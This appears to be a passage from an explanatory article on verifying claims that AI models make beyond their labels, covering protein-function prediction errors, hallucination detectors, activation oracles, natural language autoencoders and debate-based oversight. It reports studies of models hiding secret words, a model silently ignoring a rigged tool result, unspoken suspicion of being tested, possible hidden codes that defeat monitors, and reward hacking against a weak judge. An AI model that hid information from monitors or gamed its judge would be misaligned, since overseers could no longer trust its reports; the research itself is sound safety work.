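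It is hard to say how often the problem still occurs. In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) compared the model's confidence scores with DisProt's entries for 72 proteins and classed 22% of amino acids as hallucinations. But their definition covers both order predicted in disordered regions and disorder predicted in ordered ones, so the 22% is not the rate of invented structure. Also, a region with no disorder entry in DisProt is not necessarily ordered, since it may never have been tested.

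### A missing function may be an untested one

Databases of protein function have the same problem on a much larger scale. UniProt, the most widely used, contains more than 250 million protein sequences, and *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* (2024) notes that only a few have annotations based on experiments. Even a well-studied protein may have unrecorded functions. *Multi-Instance Multilabel Learning with Weak-Label for Predicting Protein Function in Electricigens* explains that biologists usually know only some of a protein's functions and can't tell from the database whether it has others.

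Researchers call this the *open-world problem*. Like a blank in an X-ray label, a missing entry may mean "no" or only that nobody looked.

Since 2010, a series of contests called the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) has addressed part of the problem by waiting for new experiments. In the first contest, as *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* describes, teams submitted predictions for proteins that had no experimental annotations. Over the following months, laboratories published experiments on some of these proteins, and the organizers scored the predictions against the results. A model couldn't have learned these results in training because they didn't exist yet.

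*On the state of protein function prediction* (2026) reports on the fourth contest, which involved 148 methods and 46,205 proteins. The organizers waited five years for results. Prediction had clearly improved since earlier contests, but performance was weaker in a new category for proteins that already had some experimental annotations before the deadline.

Waiting for new annotations doesn't remove the open-world problem. Suppose a model predicts that a protein both breaks down a sugar and binds to DNA. If a laboratory confirms the first function but doesn't test the second, the second prediction may count as a false positive even if it is correct. Laboratories also choose which proteins to study, often because of a disease or an earlier result, so the proteins that gain annotations aren't a random sample.

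Experiments designed for a prediction contest can help fill gaps in the databases. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used experimental screens that produced new annotations for hundreds of genes. A screen that tests many genes for the same function can also show which of them lack it, which databases rarely record.

### Hundreds of new enzyme functions?

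A dispute over enzymes in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how misleading a few successful tests can be. Biologists classify enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, with four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers. The first part gives the broad type of reaction, and the last is the most specific, often identifying the substance the enzyme acts on.

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts EC numbers from protein sequences. The researchers applied it to 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions lacked good experimental evidence, and it assigned EC numbers to 464. They tested three of these 464 proteins in the laboratory, and all three carried out the predicted reaction.

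de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then checked 453 of the predictions by hand, using databases and published experiments:

| Result of the review | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Less specific than the existing description | 27 |
| Correct, supported by papers that UniProt had missed | 3 |
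| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: confused with a related protein | 42 |
| Wrong: other conflict with published evidence | 77 |
| Wrong: same EC number repeated for many proteins | 126 |

The reviewers counted 166 predictions (37%) as correct and 245 (54%) as wrong. But 163 of the correct ones repeated information already in UniProt or were less specific. UniProt listed exactly the same EC number for 121 proteins, and 87% of those entries were already in the UniProt version used to build the model's training data. Only 290 predictions could have added something new, and the reviewers found good support for three of them.

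The count of errors is uncertain. Published evidence contradicted 119 predictions, or 41% of the 290. The reviewers rejected the other 126 mainly because the model had given the same number to many proteins that didn't belong to the right family, and they say most, but not all, of these repetitions were errors. For example, the model labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, which help bacteria sense their surroundings. None had a sequence resembling the known histidine kinase families, and experiments had already confirmed a different function for eight of them. The model may have used this label because it was common in its training data.

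A prediction judged correct because it matches UniProt may also be wrong. Most of UniProt's function annotations come from software that compares sequences, and the model may have made the same mistake as the software.

### How biological context exposed the errors

DeepECtransformer used only the protein's sequence, while the reviewers also considered what else the cell does. For example, the model predicted that the *E. coli* protein YjhQ makes mycothiol, a small protective molecule, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol and lacks the other genes needed to make it.

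In other cases, a different protein was already doing the predicted job. The model assigned YrhB a step in making a chemical called 6-carboxytetrahydropterin. Biologists knew that another protein, QueD, carries out this step, and that *E. coli* without a working *queD* gene can't do it. If YrhB did the same job, these bacteria should still have been able to do it at least partly. This is much stronger evidence than a blank in a database, because someone looked for the activity and found none. The test could still miss a protein that the bacteria make only in other conditions.

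Related proteins with different functions, called *paralogs*, caused subtler errors. The protein YegV belongs to a family of enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars. The model got the first three parts of YegV's EC number right but chose the wrong sugar, one that another member of the family acts on.

### One of the three confirmed functions was probably wrong

The reviewers also re-examined the three proteins that had passed laboratory tests. They accepted the prediction for YgfF, an enzyme that acts on glucose. They judged the prediction for YjdM uncertain, partly because bacteria often keep genes for the same process close together, and the YjdM gene usually isn't near the other genes for its supposed process.

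De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues rejected the third prediction, for YciO. The model had given YciO the same function as a related protein, TsaC, which helps modify the RNA molecules that carry amino acids to the ribosome. YciO did carry out TsaC's reaction in the test tube, and Kim and colleagues reported that its activity was at least six times the published activity of a similar enzyme from another bacterium. But de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC and found that it was about 20,000 times slower.

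Earlier experiments had shown that YciO doesn't do TsaC's job in living cells. YciO's gene is often next to one that helps process the ribosome's RNA, and the protein's surface has a large positively charged patch that TsaC lacks and that probably binds RNA. The reviewers think YciO may have inherited a trace of activity from an ancestor it shares with TsaC, while its main job is something else.

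The laboratory result was real, but an enzyme that can carry out a reaction in a test tube may not be responsible for it in the cell. The model's confidence score was higher for YciO (0.91) than for YgfF (0.63) or YjdM (0.61). Kim and colleagues had found that the network focused on a part of YciO that is typical of enzymes with TsaC's function. But YciO and TsaC have largely the same active site, where the reaction takes place, so recognizing that part of the sequence doesn't show which function the protein has.

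### Missing annotations found inside a model

Researchers can also find possible gaps in a database by examining a model's internal activity. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a *protein language model* that learns patterns in amino acid sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate ESM-2's internal activity into thousands of *features*, each active for a particular pattern. They then compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators have reviewed.

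One feature was active at a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. The exception therefore counted as a false positive against that database, but its sequence around the active position closely resembled the annotated examples, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for it. A second feature similarly pointed to a missing annotation for a region found in protein-cutting enzymes.

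These are probably missed findings, but the check wasn't a laboratory test. InterPro identifies protein families largely from sequence patterns, and ESM-2 also learned from sequences, so the two could share errors. InterPro also confirmed only that the motif was somewhere in the protein, not that it was where the feature was active. For a third feature, Simon and Zou suggested where several proteins might bind a sugar compound and magnesium, and said these suggestions needed further validation.

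The examples show that a feature can reveal a gap in the database, but not how often an unexpected activation does so. A follow-up by Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, compared features with more than 20 sources of annotations and checked whether the parts of different proteins that activate a feature have similar shapes. These checks broaden the evidence, but neither tests what a protein does.

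### Which claims reach the laboratory?

Laboratory tests are slow, so researchers usually test only a handful of a model's claims. Kim and colleagues tested three of 464 *E. coli* predictions, or 0.6%. They also listed 26,140 proteins for which the model's EC numbers differed from Swiss-Prot's, and described an experiment that confirmed one of these corrections. Swiss-Prot had listed an enzyme from a green alga as acting on lactate, but the experiment showed that it acted on malate, as the model had predicted. The annotators had missed this finding, but one confirmed correction is very little evidence about the other 26,139.

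The three *E. coli* proteins weren't a random sample of the 464 either. Kim and colleagues narrowed the list to 295 proteins for which only their new model had predicted a complete EC number. They kept the 179 that another program predicted would dissolve well, which makes a protein easier to test, and chose three of these at random, one from each of three broad types of enzyme. Even in a simple random sample, three successes out of three would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 29% to 100%.

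The later review found at most 45 of the 290 potentially new predictions correct, even counting all the uncertain ones as correct. If that were the chance of passing a laboratory test, three random proteins would all pass only about once in 270 tries. That would make the laboratory result unlikely, so the two groups most likely used different standards. A protein could pass the laboratory test without doing the predicted job in the cell, as YciO did.

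Testing only the most promising claims can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose a model makes 400 claims, of which 60 are true. If biologists test the ten that make the most biological sense and confirm seven, someone might apply that 70% rate to all 400 and conclude that about 280 are true. Picking promising claims is a sensible way to make discoveries, but it can't show how reliable the model is.

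Biologists can estimate what share of a model's claims are true by testing a random sample. If they tested 30 of 400 claims and confirmed five, they would estimate that 17% were true, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 35%. For a fair estimate, they would have to include claims that look implausible, report every failure, and decide in advance whether a reaction in a test tube is enough or the protein must do the same job in a living cell.

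## Can a model's confidence or internal activity reveal invention?

Laboratory tests, telescope time and years of medical follow-up are expensive, so researchers have also looked for signs of invention in the model itself. They have examined the model's stated confidence, whether it gives the same answer twice, and its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

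The simplest approach is to ask a model how sure it is, but the number a chatbot writes is usually much less useful than AlphaFold's confidence score, which is useful though imperfect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites earlier studies in which chatbots reported high confidence whether or not they were right.

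Agreement is a better signal. A developer can ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the most common answer comes back. That is easy for one-word answers, but two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

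*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times where a little-known scientist was born. If it names five towns twice each, the entropy is 2.3 bits, which suggests that it is guessing. If all ten answers name Lyon, the entropy is 0, even if the wording varies from "Lyon" to "She came from Lyon, France".

An entropy of 0 doesn't mean the answer is right. If many web pages repeat the same wrong birthplace, the chatbot may have learned it and may give it every time. An X-ray model that infers an enlarged heart from a pacemaker will also be consistent, because the pacemaker is in the picture on every run. By contrast, a real but borderline finding may appear in only some runs.

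Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 100 extra claims, of which 40 are true. Of the 60 false ones, 40 are guesses that change from run to run, and 20 are errors that the model repeats every time. A developer who keeps only the claims that recur in nearly every run is left with 36 true claims and the 20 repeated errors. The share of claims that are true rises from 40% to 64%, but more runs won't remove the remaining errors because the model makes them consistently.

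### How the benchmark affects a detector's score

Developers often call confabulations "hallucinations" and test hallucination detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of text with labeled errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed these benchmarks and concluded that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. They also call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

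Some benchmarks contain errors that models made in ordinary use. Others, such as PsiloQA, provoke errors by withholding information a model needs to answer. Still others contain errors that someone inserted on purpose. As with planted planets and peptides, success on artificial errors doesn't guarantee success on natural ones. Agreement should look particularly good on a benchmark like PsiloQA, because a model without the information it needs has to guess, and guesses tend to vary.

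Benchmarks also define errors differently. Some count any statement that a supplied source doesn't support, while others count only false statements. A true statement that the source omits is an error only under the first definition. A detector built for the first kind of benchmark would be useless for finding what annotators missed, because it would flag every extra claim, true or false.

Even the scoring rule can change the result. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers in which several people had marked the false passages, and scored one person's marks against the others' as if they were a detector's output. They scored the same marks first against the passages that most of the others had marked, then against everything that any of them had marked. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.07 under a rule that requires an exact match, but rose from 0.41 to 0.75 under their own proposed rule,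 which counts any mark inside a reference passage as correct. They report a weakness in their rule, which gives a perfect score to a detector that marks a single character in each false passage.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

A more ambitious approach is to examine what a model represents internally. When a model labels a patient's heart as enlarged, this might show whether it had detected the outline of the heart or only a pacemaker, and so whether it had grounds for its claim. It couldn't show whether the heart is enlarged, because a model can represent something false.

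*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each plan, or series of actions, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity. The developers train an extra component, the *reporter*, to use this activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

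They can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- A *direct translator* puts what the AI represents about the diamond into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answer. But when a thief has faked the video, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

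Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Each label records what a person believed, so a perfect human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator matches only those where the person was right. A thousand correct labels leave the two tied. If ten are wrong, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 99%, and a million labels with the same error rate would leave the same gap.

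The X-ray model has the same problem. A reporter trained on radiologists' reports might learn to answer whether the model has detected an enlarged heart, or whether a radiologist would have mentioned one. These answers differ on films where the radiologist missed an enlarged heart, and there the label favors the reporter that predicts the radiologist. Ultrasound scans of those patients could show which question the reporter learned to answer, but for many tasks nobody has a better method for checking the cases that annotators get wrong.

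Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator. Direct translation might be the more natural solution, they think, since the AI has already worked out what is going on. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they keep looking if a method could plausibly fail.

### Asking a second model about the first

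An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. To find out when such answers are reliable, Torrielli and colleagues used language models with a planted truth, a secret word that the models had learned to hint at without ever saying. The oracle received a model's activations but none of its text, and had to name the word. There were 20 possible words, so without the activations an oracle could be right at most one time in 20.

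Four oracles each made 6,000 attempts to name the right word and succeeded in 22% to 43% of them. The table shows how well different confidence scores separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
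|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the reply "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Agreement across 20 answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Probability among the 20 possible words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were uninformative. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another gave one right and one wrong answer about a model that was hiding the word "blue", and wrote that it was 100% confident in both. Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated answers gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The second row of the table uses the same question as the first, but the researchers read the probabilities the oracle assigned to five fixed replies instead of letting it write a number. So the oracles had information about their own reliability that their written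 scores didn't reflect.

The last method also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, because the right word was compared only with the other 19. When the oracles could write anything, nearly all their wrong answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". But the method needs a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown goal in a model doesn't have. Measuring agreement doesn't require a list, but it may work less well when the wrong answers are specific and plausible. Torrielli and colleagues warn that confident wrong answers remain possible.

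An oracle can also fail to report something that is there, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model isn't hiding anything. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of a model that was hiding a word made the oracle worse at naming that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A simple classifier could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present but didn't reach the answer. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in every training example.

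### Turning activity into words and back

A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may answer yes for that reason alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no question. The paper comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

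A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match. The researchers measure the match as the fraction of variance explained,

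FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, *h̄* is the average activation and E is the average over many cases. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody has to label what an activation means, but the two models still started from an outsider's guesses about the model, which a simulator could copy. They produced nonsense unless the researchers first trained them on examples. The researchers got these examples by showing Claude passages of text and asking it to describe what a language model reading each one must be "thinking about".

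### Hidden information that other methods confirmed

Some NLA descriptions led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, and once replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The training data were independent evidence, because the NLA had described only the model's activity.

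In another test, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how parts of a network influence its output, supported this.

The researchers also tested descriptions by changing them. When the model was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activity mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts, though it sometimes produced odd text instead. This shows that the description had captured something the model was using.

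Checking is harder when the claim is about a belief. NLA descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested when it hadn't written so. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic never raised the share of responses flagged and often lowered it.

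We would expect these changes if the descriptions track a real suspicion, but the changes don't show how often the model has one. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the NLA flagged. Even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### Most claims had no support in the text

NLA descriptions also contain many inventions. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In a check of descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about the text's general theme, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about other details.

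*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found even higher rates in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. One AI judge compared each claim in a description with the text the model had been reading. Another judge saw only the description and either answered questions about the text or chose the text's true continuation from ten options.

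| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can be useful even if it is mostly wrong, as one of Lek and colleagues' examples shows. The text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name, but it included three different made-up names for him. That is enough to recognize the right continuation, but it would mislead anyone who wanted the name.

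However, the share of unsupported claims can differ from the share of false ones, because a model can represent things that the text never states. If a description mentions "rabbit" before the model has written that rhyme, or "Russian" when the user has written only English, a judge who sees only the text so far will count the claim as unsupported and miss a real finding. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assesses support in the text, not how well a description captures the model's internal computation.

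This objection doesn't apply to claims about the text that the text contradicts, such as the invented names. Those claims can serve as control items for the ones nobody can check. If a verbalizer often invents details of a passage we can read, we have less reason to trust what it says about thoughts we can't read. The error rates for the two kinds of claims could still differ, and nobody has measured the rate for claims about thoughts.

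Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring words. This is another form of agreement and has the same weakness, because the same verbalizer describes each word from similar activations and may repeat a mistake. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

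More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise when they trained NLAs on three open models. Their alternative training reward, Flow-NLA, lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

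*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from a description. For example, a verbalizer could always write "Spanish" when the activation represents Russian, and "Russian" when it represents Spanish. If the reconstructor swaps them back, the score doesn't change, but a reader will get the language wrong.

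Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. That is good evidence against a code in the wording, but translation would preserve a consistent swap of meanings. Denamganaï tested for such private meanings by using a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. It did no worse than the verbalizer's original partner for one of two models, and somewhat worse for the other.

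In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, reconstruction depended little on whether the explanations were true. Researchers trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's sincere guesses and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the second NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the first (70%), although an AI judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. The first NLA did better on plausibility, but still only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

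Even the deliberately false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a few true details like this may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. False claims may also carry information if they follow a pattern. If a verbalizer always invents a king when the text is about a dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to associate that king with a dynasty. The result comes from one small model, and Claude Opus 4.6's NLA had a much higher share of supported claims. But the result still rules out using the reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true.

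### Tests with mismatched explanations

A fairer test is whether a description helps someone choose between a true statement and a similar false one. Lek and colleagues compared the right description with one from a closely related text that had a different answer. In one text, for instance, Alice might lend a book to Bob, while in the other he lends one to her. If *y* is the correct answer, the score is

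log [*P*(*y* | right description) / *P*(*y* | mismatched description)],

where an AI judge supplies the probabilities. A description that conveys only that someone lent a book scores 0. In three models, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 before reconstruction training to 1.2–2.4 early in it. The right description then made the correct answer typically 3 to 11 times as probable as the mismatched one did. Part of this ratio may reflect how misleading the mismatched descriptions were, but the descriptions clearly carried more than the topic.

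Denamganaï set a harder task with about 190 real conversations between users and chatbots. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. An AI judge had to rank the true account above the false ones. A judge might do this partly by picking the account that sounds more natural, so Denamganaï also tested it with evidence from the wrong conversation to get a baseline score. The reported gain is the improvement over that baseline with the right evidence, divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score. For example, if a judge scored 40% with the wrong evidence and 47% with the right evidence, the gain would be 7/60, or about 12%.

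Judges who read the NLA descriptions had a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when judges had the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they preserved the subject but lost most of the details that separated true accounts from false ones. An activation oracle did little better, with a gain of 19%.

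Anyone can learn facts about a conversation by reading it. NLAs would be more valuable for revealing facts about the model's own processing, so Denamganaï also tested whether they reveal that a hint caused the model's answer. Some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and running the model again without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could find this information in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges reading them recovered little of the information.

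### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic nevertheless relies on such tools more than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may become less effective for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now monitors its models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

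A monitor doesn't need every description to be true if people investigate what it flags. The descriptions that mentioned Russian were useful because the researchers learned from them which training data to search. Without the faulty examples they found there, the idea that the model had mistaken its user for a Russian speaker would have remained a plausible guess.

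## Can other AI systems help people judge claims they cannot check?

Some work is too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI on such work, usually with help from a second AI system. The second system either breaks a claim into parts the person can check or finds the one doubtful part, so the person needs to check only that part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one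 installed. A person can quickly check which version is installed without reading the rest of the code.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To make sure the bugs were hard to find, they checked that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

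Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without being told who or what wrote them. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or problems that didn't exist. The raters agreed more with each other when they knew about one real bug. They tended to overrate their own bug descriptions, so in the final evaluation nobody rated their own work.

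CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more problems. A similar test used natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. Neither test measured how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

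McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". That rating is the reference label here, so each problem CriticGPT reported is an extra claim. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

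Part of this difference could come from the critic picking out worse answers, and part from its critiques persuading the reviewers. If the critic had flagged answers at random, only 6% of them would have had a serious problem. Reviewers who accepted every true complaint and 19% of the false ones would still have reported problems in 24% of the flagged answers. Accepting that many false complaints is plausible, given how many false marks the pathologists in Marzahl and colleagues' study left in place.

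### Catching more and inventing more

Critiques that made more complaints caught more bugs but also contained more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of

quality score + *λ* × number of passages criticized.

The quality score came from a model trained to predict contractors' ratings. Raising *λ* produces longer critiques, which catch more problems but also invent more. The researchers didn't know which balance between the two would be best for training ChatGPT.

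Contractors who started from the critic's comments balanced thoroughness against invented problems better than the critic could at any setting. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other contractors preferred these joint critiques to unaided ones more than 60% of the time. It also reports that people sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

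### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

More recent experiments often replace the human reviewer with a weaker AI model, which makes it easier to test many combinations. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers then added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's F1 score, in percentage points.

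| Task | Model that answered and criticized | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read, tending instead to summarize the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it seems worth testing whether a critic is more accurate than its judge before relying on it. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further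 replies from either side made no measurable difference.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge, whose verdicts set the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They then added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Although a critic can also learn to mislead the judge, this judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers instead.

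In early runs, however, the critic learned to win on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favored longer critiques. Such a critic would get nearly all extra claims rejected, including the true ones. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which also restricted how much a critic could explain.

### Debate between two models

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and gave a mathematical reason to expect it to work. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other chooses the one it disputes. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds reduce about a million steps to one. A false conclusion must depend on a false step, and a capable opponent will choose the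 claims that lead to it.

In principle, a judge with limited time could listen to two AI systems debate and settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would need. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false step in the other's argument.

Experiments with real judges usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known technologies and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the technology.

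| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technologies | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved significantly after a debate, but their final accuracy may have been no better than chance. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing between the two statements. More confident people were right more often. Among people who had seen a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right overall, while the 28% who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time.

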